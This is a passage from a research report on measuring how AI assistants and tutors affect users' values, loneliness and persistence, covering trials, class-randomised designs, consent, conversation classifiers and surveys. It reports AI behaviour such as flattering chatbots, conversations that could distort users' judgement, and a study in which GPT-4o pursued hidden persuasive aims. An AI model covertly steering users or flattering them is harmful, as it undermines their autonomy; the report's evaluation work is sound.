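The study's main weakness is attrition. At the end of the fortnight, 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the survey, but only 74 per cent of the one-day group did. Pay may explain the gap, since the two-week group earned $80 for abstaining and the one-day group earned $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and abstaining for two weeks would look more beneficial than it is. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to account for the uneven losses. Reweighting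 helps as long as the people who left resembled those who stayed on traits the study didn't measure.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. This may be a lasting effect of the short break, or it may have persisted because the two-week group was still using AI less than the others. People in that group said they were, but usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups.

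The study is also relevant to Fang's results on heavy users. The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how long people said they spent with AI each day, whereas the heaviest users should have benefited most if every extra minute with a chatbot made people lonelier. This isn't decisive, because self-reported minutes are unreliable and everyone in the study used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The benefit was larger among people who had had an account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time.

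Paying people to stop using AI is a poor way to look for changes in values, because it shows which effects depend on continued use. Loneliness can fall within days if people start asking their colleagues for help again. But if a year with the careers assistant has persuaded Ines that her own wishes come first, she won't change her mind because she has gone two weeks without it. A study that found no difference after two weeks therefore couldn't distinguish a lasting influence from no influence. It would also leave out anyone who depends on AI too much to give it up for $40 a week.

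### What these trials measured

None of these trials reports a measure of values. Ibrahim and colleagues measured "self-enhancement", but they meant rating oneself above other people, not the group of values that Schwartz calls by the same name.

| Trial | Attitudes, beliefs and preferences | Dispositions and conduct | Well-being and social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and colleagues | One economic policy | – | – |
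| Fang and colleagues | – | Time with the chatbot, compulsive use | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence |
| Shi and colleagues (same trial) | Whether to take personal issues to an AI or a human | – | – |
| *Tailored to you* | Comfort with AI and human advice, approval of closeness to chatbots | Accepting an AI's suggestions in a task, disclosing personal information | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Leaning towards AI or people for advice | Intellectual humility (self-reported) | Satisfaction with social life, feeling understood |
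| Kirk and colleagues | AI consciousness, AI as friend or tool, wish for AI companionship | Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot | Emotional and social health, sadness at parting |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | AI use, time spent with people | Loneliness, social support, mood |

Most of the attitudes in the table are about AI. These trials give fairly good evidence that weeks of conversation can change how people regard chatbots and whom they would turn to for support. They provide almost no evidence on whether an assistant changes what its users want from life. Measures of well-being can't replace measures of values, because Ines could change her priorities completely without becoming any happier or lonelier.

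The table also has few entries for behaviour, and some of those are self-reports. Kirk's goodbye task shows that a behavioural measure can be simple. At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. People who had used it for a month had twice the odds of doing so of people who had used it once, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, which weakens that comparison too.

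### A schedule for six months

The schedule below for the careers assistant allows 14 weeks of use, nearly twice as long as Kalla's experiment, and then 12 weeks without the assistant to see whether any effects last. Researchers randomly assign each pupil to the standard assistant, a version that asks as often about other people's needs as about the pupil's own wishes, or a human careers adviser. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of the slant in the standard assistant's questions, and comparing each with the adviser measures the effect of the assistant as a whole.

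Pupils in all three groups receive the same payment, and only for answering surveys. Paying them to use the assistant could change how often they choose to use it, which the study needs to measure. Pupils who stop using it stay in the study and keep getting the surveys. Otherwise, the researchers would be comparing pupils who liked the assistant enough to keep using it with everyone in the adviser group.

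| When | What the researchers do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Measure the importance of independence and family duty, what pupils mean by "independent", and how far a strong and a weak argument move them. A random fifth of pupils skip these questions | A baseline, and a check on whether answering the questions changes pupils |
| Week 1 | Assign pupils to the three groups | Groups that differ only by chance |
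| Weeks 1 to 14 | Log, with consent, how often pupils discuss careers and how many questions the assistant asks about their own wishes and about other people's needs | Actual exposure |
| Every week to week 14 | Ask all three groups one question about their use of other AI systems for careers advice | How much the comparison has been diluted |
| Every second week to week 14 | Send both versions the same 50 test messages | Whether an update has changed either version |
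| Weeks 5 and 10 | Give a short parallel form of the values questions | Whether a change comes early and fades, or builds up slowly |
| Week 14 | Repeat all the week 0 measures with every pupil, then end access to both versions | The main result |
| Week 26 | Repeat the measures, ask about AI use since week 14, and then show pupils who had the assistant a summary of what it asked them | How much of the change remains, and whether pupils welcome it |

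## Studying AI tutors and their pupils

Nearly everyone in the AI experiments described so far was an adult, although children are the heavier users. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 35 per cent of the children who use chatbots do so daily, and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. A British school that tests a tutor will therefore struggle to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI. It also faces problems that adult studies mostly avoid, because pupils learn in classes and other people usually make decisions for them.

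### What studies of tutors measure

Most trials of AI tutors measure learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by the AI did at least as well on every learning outcome as pupils who chatted with human tutors. Human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before pupils saw it and approved 76.4 per cent unchanged or with tiny edits, so the trial tested an AI tutor under human supervision.

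*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a larger trial in GCSE science, which English pupils study until about 16. Pupils with access to Medly, an AI platform, scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last one, and the control group lost a larger share of its pupils (33.2 per cent) than the Medly group (27.7 per cent). Such losses would be an even bigger problem in a study of persistence, because pupils who give up easily may also be more likely to miss the final test.

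Researchers who look beyond learning mostly ask about satisfaction, motivation, confidence and anxiety. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) cites two meta-analyses. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that teaching with ChatGPT improved motivation and feelings compared with learning without it. Kaliisa and colleagues (2026) found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback, either in learning or in what students thought of the feedback. The results are compatible because only the second meta-analysis compares AI with a person.

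Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65 per cent of students in the humanities and social sciences said that AI had increased their motivation to learn, and 13 per cent said that it had reduced it. These students were guessing how motivated they would have been without AI. Comparing heavy and light users doesn't solve the problem, because AI use and motivation may each affect the other. *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a survey of 6,793 Mexican high school students, found that students with different levels of confidence and interest in a subject used AI differently.

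Studies of self-efficacy, the belief that one can achieve a particular goal, also conflict. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) describes one study in which programming students who used AI earlier and more often had lower self-efficacy, and another in which some students' self-efficacy rose after using AI. According to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), frequent users in a third study reported more confidence and more dependence on technology.

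None of the findings in this section is about values. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing character. It randomly assigned adults to work with or without an AI, then counted how often they gave up. Those who had worked with the AI gave up within minutes of its removal.

### When students believe the tutor is human

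When researchers compare an AI tutor with a human one, the tutors' messages normally differ, and so does the student's belief about who is writing them. Vu and colleagues tried to vary only the belief. They gave 27 computer science students, aged 18 or 19, two half-hour sessions of tutoring by text, and told them that one tutor was human and the other was an AI. In fact, the same person wrote all the messages, following the same guidelines. To explain why the "AI" took so long to reply, the researchers said they had slowed it down to give students time to think.

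| Rating after the session | Highest possible score | Median, "human" tutor | Median, "AI" tutor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the student's autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.08 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Relatedness (connection with the tutor) | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Vu and colleagues made four comparisons, so they required a value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. Interviews make the difference in relatedness more believable, since eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. But five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human", and some said the pressure made them try harder.

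A study of 27 people can miss quite large effects. The researchers didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students remarked that the "human" resembled an AI. The person tutoring knew which role they were playing with the first ten students, and the researchers hid it after that. Even a clear result would only have been about students' feelings toward a tutor they had known for half an hour.

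### Encouragement and the next message

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) looked at what students in an undergraduate course on AI wrote after a tutor encouraged them. They found 1,718 cases where a student was still confused after an explanation. In 198 of these, the tutor's reply offered encouragement or acknowledged the difficulty.

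Students showed signs of understanding in their next message 10.1 per cent of the time after an encouraging reply and 11.9 per cent after other replies. They were still confused 31.3 per cent of the time after an encouraging reply and 25.1 per cent after other replies. Adjusted for the reply's length and whether it contained an example, the odds ratios were 1.03 for understanding (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 1.67) and 1.16 for confusion (0.81 to 1.68), where 1 means no difference.

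No link was detected, but the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial one. Encouragement could have lowered the share who understood from about 12 per cent to about 8, or raised it to about 18. The tutor may also have been more encouraging when students were in serious trouble, which would hide a benefit. "Understanding" included moving on to a new topic without further complaint, which a student who has given up might also do. A single message is too short a period to show whether encouragement makes students more persistent.

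### Why liking a tutor is weak evidence

Sharmin and colleagues also describe earlier research in which praise and emojis made feedback feel more helpful and reduced anger, without necessarily affecting students' engagement or the quality of their work. Liking a tutor is an attitude towards the tutor, so to find out whether students' dispositions have changed, researchers need to measure them when the tutor is absent.

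In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) asked 13 students and teachers how useful and easy to use they found a programming tutor, and whether they intended to use it. These questions come from a standard model of technology acceptance. They are sensible for a pilot, because a tutor can't teach pupils who won't use it. But a pupil could rate the tutor highly on all of them because it saves her from having to think.

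Effort is often unpleasant, so pupils may even be less satisfied when they learn more. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. A tutor that makes pupils struggle productively may therefore get worse ratings than one that gives them answers. Similarly, most people in Ibrahim's experiment chose to continue with the flattering chatbot.

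### How a tutor could teach values without a lesson on them

An AI mathematics tutor can influence a pupil's perseverance or obedience without mentioning either. It responds to her work hundreds of times a term, and she may learn from the pattern of its responses. The table lists four ways this could happen and, for each, something researchers can observe once the tutor is switched off.

| What the tutor does | What a pupil might pick up | What to observe without the tutor |
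|---|---|---|
| Praises quick answers, or praises second attempts | Which kind of work deserves admiration | Whether she picks a short easy task or a long hard one |
| Gives answers on request, or only hints | Whether a hard problem is hers to solve | How long she works on a hard problem before skipping it |
| Takes its examples from business, or from nature | What the subject is for | Which project she picks from a balanced list |
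| Gives way when she objects, insists, or asks for her reasons | Whether objecting is worthwhile, and what should settle it | Whether she challenges wrong marks more often than right ones |

To test one route, researchers should randomly vary that behaviour and keep the others fixed.

In Vu's study, the guidelines suggested praising students who succeeded at the first attempt with "Nice work, you did that without help!" This praise could build independence or teach students that asking for help is second best. A study should therefore also record whether students ask a teacher for help when they need it. Praise may also carry less weight when it comes from an AI. Vu's study cites a 2009 experiment in which some students discounted praise that they thought came from a computer, because they assumed it praised everyone.

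**Answers.** Liu and colleagues provide the best model for testing this route. In their first experiment, adults solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem was a choice not to try.

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues was flawed because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared when the AI did. The third experiment used reading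 comprehension.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems skipped after using AI | Problems skipped by control group | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 SD (0.04 to 0.51) |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 SD (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 SD (0.11 to 0.72) |

The largest and best-designed experiment on fractions found the smallest difference, which could be due to chance. The precision-weighted average of its result and the reading experiment's is about 0.17 SD, which is fair evidence of a small effect immediately after the AI is removed. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had used it for hints skipped 5 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers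 may have been less willing to work in the first place.

Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Participants may just have been annoyed at losing a helpful tool, and their marks didn't depend on the result. To test whether pupils' disposition has changed, researchers could set them a hard problem in another subject the next day and record how long they try and whether they succeed. They need both measures because a pupil who has learned less may find the problem harder and skip it sooner without being less persistent. Using a problem far too hard for anyone in the class reduces this confound, provided the teacher explains afterwards.

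Whether a tutor gives answers can itself affect students. Happe and colleagues instructed their tutor to give tips and guiding questions but never solutions. In Vu's study, three students found it demotivating when the tutor offered them the answer, because they thought this meant it had lost confidence in them.

Happe's tutor supports a course called "Save the Bees", where pupils learn programming by analysing bees' flights and building websites about the insects' decline. The course might make pupils care more about nature, which its designers would presumably welcome. To find out, researchers could give half the classes the same exercises using data from a shop instead, then later offer every pupil a choice of projects and compare their choices.

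**Disagreement.** Pupils may learn that insisting works if a tutor always backs down, or that arguing is pointless if it never does. Favero and colleagues worry that ready-made answers encourage intellectual conformity. Researchers can return a worksheet with two correct answers and two errors all marked wrong, then count the objections to each kind of mark. A pupil who contests all four marks shows no better judgment than one who contests none. The researchers should correct the false marks before the lesson ends.

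### Teaching in classes

Schools usually have to give a tutor to a whole class or to none of it. Pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and a set of local norms, so their answers resemble each other, and each extra pupil adds less information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With *m* pupils in each class, the design effect is the factor by which assigning whole classes increases the variance of the estimate:

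$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 1,200 pupils are in 40 classes of 30, half of the classes get the tutor, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the pupils give about as much information as 490 independent pupils (1,200 ÷ 2.45). The margin of error on the difference between the groups rises from 0.11 SD to 0.18 SD. Researchers who ignored the classes would report the smaller margin and could easily mistake the effect of a few good teachers for an effect of the tutor.

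If ρ were 0.15, which is plausible for conduct that depends on what classmates do, the same pupils would provide only as much information as about 224 independent pupils. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ for their own measure before deciding how many classes to recruit.

Adding classes helps much more than adding pupils to the same classes. With 40 classes and ρ at 0.05, a study can never provide more information than 800 independent pupils would (40 ÷ 0.05), however large the classes are. Questioning 10 pupils in each of 120 classes takes 1,200 questionnaires and provides about as much information as 828 independent pupils. A baseline measure also helps, especially if it accounts for much of the difference between classes.

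Randomly assigning pupils within each class removes most of the differences between teachers and requires fewer pupils. However, the tutor can also affect pupils who don't have it, which is called spillover. They may borrow a friend's login or copy their classmates' habits. If the tutor raises persistence by 0.20 SD among its users and by 0.05 SD among classmates without it, the comparison within the class shows an effect of only 0.15 SD.

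To measure spillover, researchers can randomly assign classes to have the tutor for none, half or all of their pupils. They can then measure the spillover by comparing pupils without the tutor in the half-and-half classes with pupils in the classes that have none. To measure the effect a school would get by buying the tutor, they can compare the classes where everyone has it with the classes where nobody does.

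That effect includes whatever teachers do in response. A teacher with fewer questions to answer may spend more time with pupils who struggle, or may set harder homework because the tutor can help. If pupils become more persistent, the extra attention may be the reason. The trial is still valid for a school, since its teachers will respond to the tutor too, but this undermines a claim about the effect of talking to the tutor. Observers should record how teachers spend their time in both groups. If one teacher takes several classes, they should all go into the same group, because otherwise she may use the tutor's methods in classes that don't have it.

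### Questions that children understand

Questionnaires written for adults can confuse children. Vu's questionnaire includes the statement "The tutor does not seem to like me much", so a child who feels liked has to disagree with a negative. Other items are ambiguous for people of any age. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026) includes the item "My attitudes toward GenAI changed over time in this course". Students would agree with this whether they had come to love AI or hate it.

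Before a study, researchers should ask ten or fifteen pupils of each age to explain every item in their own words and give an example. If a nine-year-old says that "independent" means being allowed to walk home alone, her score on that item will reflect her parents' rules. Reading the questions aloud stops weak readers from guessing. Younger children can rank pictures of someone helping, winning or exploring by importance instead of using rating scales.

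A year with a tutor can also improve pupils' reading or teach them new words, which may change how they understand the questions. Researchers should therefore repeat these interviews in both groups at the end to catch any such response shift.

### Consent and privacy

*AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that consent to educational technology is often nominal, because students understand little about what companies collect and have little power to refuse. In a study of values, parents should therefore see the actual questions before they decide, and pupils should be able to refuse even if their parents agree. Someone from outside the school should ask for volunteers, because it is difficult for pupils to refuse a teacher in front of the class.

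Agreeing to use a tutor is different from agreeing to answer questions about oneself. A pupil who declines the questions should still get the same lessons. If the whole class is using the tutor, the school also needs an alternative for pupils who don't want it. Researchers should report how many pupils refused in each group.

Pupils can reveal more than they realise when they answer questions about values. An answer about duty to family reveals something about the parents, and answers about tradition may indicate religion, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Researchers can keep names apart from answers, deny both the school and the tutor's maker access to individual responses, and set a date for deleting them. They can also give each pupil a randomly chosen third of the questions, so that nobody holds a complete profile of any child. The averages for large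 groups are then less precise but still usable.

Privacy also affects the results. Favero and colleagues warn that pupils who think the system records everything may avoid experimenting and making mistakes. If researchers use a tutor's logs to measure persistence and pupils know it, some will leave a problem open on the screen to look hard-working. An anonymous task on paper is less likely to cause this.

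### The objection that schools should not measure values

Some people think no safeguard is enough, because pupils have to attend school and an institution with power over them should not ask about their values. Scores also tend to become targets. Once a school has an average score for perseverance, someone will want to raise it, and pupils will then have the same reason to give approved answers as when teachers grade attitudes.

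The best reply is that the study judges the tutor, so evaluators need only averages for large groups over a limited period and have no use for any one pupil's score. If a school refuses to measure, the tutor will still influence its pupils by praising some things and ignoring others, and the school won't know the effect. Reading transcripts is less intrusive, but it shows only what the tutor did.

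This reply doesn't justify routine surveys of values or a file on each child's character. It also doesn't fully answer a stronger version of the objection, that a company or a government could use the same averages to learn how to steer pupils more effectively. Having independent researchers run the studies and publish the results reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

It therefore makes sense to start with how pupils go about ordinary schoolwork, such as whether they check an answer or stay with a problem, which teachers already see every day. Researchers should ask about religion, politics or family only if they have a specific reason to suspect that the tutor affects pupils' attitudes to them. If a school can't guarantee that nobody will use the answers to judge individual pupils, it should leave those questions out.

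## Using conversation records, surveys and simulated users

A school that decides not to ask its pupils about family or politics, or an evaluator who can't afford a trial, can still learn something about an AI tutor. They can read users' conversations with the system, track users' habits and attitudes through repeated surveys, or test the model without real users. These methods are cheaper than an experiment, but none involves assigning people to different conditions, so none can fully show how the system's behaviour affects people.

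### Labelling millions of conversations

Companies hold far more conversations than anyone could read, and most users would object to having theirs read. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automated classifiers instead. Each classifier uses a language model to label a conversation yes, no or unsure on one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers, on themes such as loneliness and dependence, run first. The other twenty look for specific signs and run only on conversations that a related broad classifier has labelled yes.

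A classifier that checks every message and marks the whole conversation when any message triggers it is more likely to mark a long conversation by mistake than a short one. With a false alarm on 1 per cent of messages, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent in a conversation of ten messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 per cent in a conversation of a hundred. People who have long conversations would then look more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues had the model judge each conversation as a whole for ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

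The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million spoken conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The conversations came from a random sample of voice users and from heavy users, defined as anyone among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day of the study. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. In the top tenth, emotional signs were common, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

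The same project shows how conversation records can mislead researchers about cause and effect. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the project's four-week trial, by Fang and colleagues, people randomly assigned to voice showed no clear increase in emotional signs. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

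### Conversations that may weaken a user's own judgement

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and his co-authors looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows whether the harm happened. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the disempowerment potential of the remaining 110,233 from none to severe.

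The most common severe type was potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The other two severe types were rarer, though still above one in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. A careers assistant like Ines's deals mostly with personal decisions, so the overall average would be a poor guide to its rate.

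The rates are per conversation, but parents or regulators will usually want to know how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year. If severe cases fall on users at random, about 14 per cent of users will have at least one in a year. If each affected user has 50 such conversations, only 0.3 per cent of users are affected, but those users are affected badly. Phang's results make it more likely that severe cases are concentrated in a small group of users, but Sharma's team couldn't tell because they analysed conversations one at a time.

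They also searched for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values, typically sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. The search found no case of a distorted value judgement.

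That last result offers only weak reassurance about the outcome most relevant to this report. The team had no real example of a distorted value judgement to test the classifier on, so nobody knows whether it would recognise one. Evaluators in this position can write examples themselves, mix them into ordinary conversations and count how many the classifier finds.

### Checking the labels

To check the ratings of potential, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The larger model's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. This agreement is decent, but rare categories need a much stricter test. The 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly called one in 200 of the screened conversations severe, that would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half the total. Fifty conversations are far too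 few to detect an error rate of one in 200. Users had also given all 50 a thumbs up or down, and such conversations may differ from ordinary ones.

The screening step also wrongly excludes some conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it threw out about 12 per cent of those that the larger model rated as having moderate or severe potential.

Evaluators who can get permission to read some transcripts should therefore sample both the conversations that the classifier flagged and those it passed over. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of conversations, and human readers agree with 80 per cent of the flags. They also read 500 unflagged conversations and find two that it missed. The corrected rate is

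$$(0.01 \times 0.80) + (0.99 \times 0.004) = 0.012$$

or 1.2 per cent, and a third of the true cases are among the conversations that looked clean. With only two misses, the estimate is still rough. An evaluator comparing two assistants also has to check that the errors are similar for both, as with any score computed from text.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose Ines writes to her assistant, "You're right, I should put myself first." She may have changed her mind, or she may be ending the conversation politely. If she did change her mind, she may change it back after talking to her father that evening. Even if a classifier labels her sentence perfectly, we can't tell from the label whether her view changed or whether the change lasted.

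Linking conversation records to a questionnaire helps check what the classifiers detect. Phang and colleagues did this for around 400 people and found that those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect a real feeling, but not that the conversations caused it. One weakness is that the survey appeared in a pop-up that users could ignore. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* also notes that the project excluded anyone who reported being under 18, so a school can't apply the project's rates to its pupils.

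Users' ratings also miss some harms, because people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. Their ratings were below average when they had taken an action they regretted, but not when they had adopted a false belief.

Transcripts also reflect the user's behaviour as well as the system's. In nearly all the conversations where Claude might have replaced someone's value judgement, the user had asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" If one assistant's records contain more verdicts than another's, this may be because its users ask for more. To compare the assistants, evaluators have to send both the same messages.

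### Which came first?

Surveys can measure things that transcripts leave out, but a single survey can't establish what caused what. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a survey in which using chatbots mainly for companionship correlated with well-being at −0.47. Chatbots may have made these people unhappy, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy. The second possibility, called reverse causation, is also a problem when surveys measure values. For example, pupils who already want to leave home have more reason to consult a careers assistant, so its users would value independence more than other pupils even if the assistant had no influence on them.

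Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers work out the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In any one survey, 26 to 30 per cent said they used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions.

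The usual way to analyse such data is a cross-lagged model, in which each variable predicts the other's later value. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

$$\text{loneliness}_{t+1} = a \times \text{loneliness}_t + b \times \text{use}_t + \text{error}$$

$$\text{use}_{t+1} = c \times \text{use}_t + d \times \text{loneliness}_t + \text{error}$$

If *b* is positive, of two people equally lonely in January, the one who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier in May. If *d* is positive, of two people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier one tended to use them more later. More elaborate versions compare each person with her own average, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

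When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and vice versa. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions.

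Dunn's explanation for the difference, reported in Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly move it. Measurement error could produce the same pattern, because heavier users may have been lonelier from the start than their scores showed, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Imagine that chatbots have no effect, that nobody's true loneliness changes, and that use correlates 0.3 with true loneliness. If ρ is the reliability of the loneliness score and *r* is its correlation with use, and all the variables are in SD units, the model returns

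$$b = \frac{r(1-\rho)}{1-r^2}, \qquad r = 0.3\sqrt{\rho}$$

The false effect is 0.10 when reliability is 0.6 and 0.03 when it is 0.9. A single question is usually less reliable than a broad scale, so it would produce a larger false effect. Asking several questions about isolation would help separate the two explanations.

Life events can also raise both loneliness and chatbot use, so Folk and Dunn asked about several of them. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain why loneliness and chatbot use go together. Each survey covered the previous four months, so an effect that lasted less than two weeks would be hard to detect.

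Experiments give only weak support to the idea that chatbots can worsen loneliness. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, habitual users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot, messaging another student, or writing short journal entries. Loneliness fell most among those who messaged another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* adds that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Two weeks may be too short to detect such an effect, and students told to use a chatbot may differ from people who seek one out.

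### When a company changes the model overnight

Sometimes a company changes what all its users experience on a date the users didn't choose. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the timing partly substitutes for random assignment. One user's circumstances, such as a bad week, can't have caused a worldwide update.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study of two such updates by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than the model before it. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

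| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

Many users described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". The change was so large and fast that it is hard to attribute to a general trend. But these are percentages of posts, and unhappy people may post more often. If a forum had 870 other posts in both months, a rise from 130 negative posts to 533 would take the negative share from 13 to 38 per cent, and a few hundred people posting several times each could account for that rise. Following the same accounts and counting people instead of posts would give a better estimate. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are more likely than the public to be heavy users.

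A comparison group, such as the forum of a rival app that had not changed, would help too. Replika updated its app after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns. If it had changed the app only in Italy, users elsewhere could have served as controls. OpenAI announced its update in advance, so some users may have reacted before it arrived, which would make the update's effect look smaller.

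A change that coincides with a model update may have other causes. In conversations that Claude users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after new models came out in May 2025. But *Who's in Charge?* reports that the rise took months, whereas an effect of the new models alone should have been sudden. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude.

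Both updates studied by De Freitas took something away, so they show how people react to losing a companion's warmth, not how having it had affected them. To measure an update's effect on values, an evaluator needs a survey that is already running when the update arrives. If the makers of Ines's assistant rebalanced its questions in March for half of their schools, an evaluator could compare how pupils' priorities changed from February to May in the two groups of schools.

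### Giving a values questionnaire to the model

Researchers can give a model Schwartz's 57 descriptions of people and ask how similar it is to each. The answers form a profile of values, perhaps high on tolerance and low on power. If the ranking of values changes when researchers shuffle or reword the items, the model has no stable profile. Even a stable profile is hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such scales suit people, for whom psychologists developed them, and that a model's text only superficially resembles human behaviour. People who rate independence highly tend to act on it in recognisable ways, but researchers can't assume that a model with the same rating will.

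Counting the assistant's slanted questions, as in the outcome statement for the careers assistant, is more direct because it measures something a pupil would encounter.

Neither result predicts what happens to users. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 British and American adults to discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making overwork seem normal, and in others a hidden helpful one, such as encouraging rest. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far their ratings moved in the direction the model was pushing.

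| Hidden aim | General advice | Advice tailored to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Helpful | −2.8 | −0.4 |

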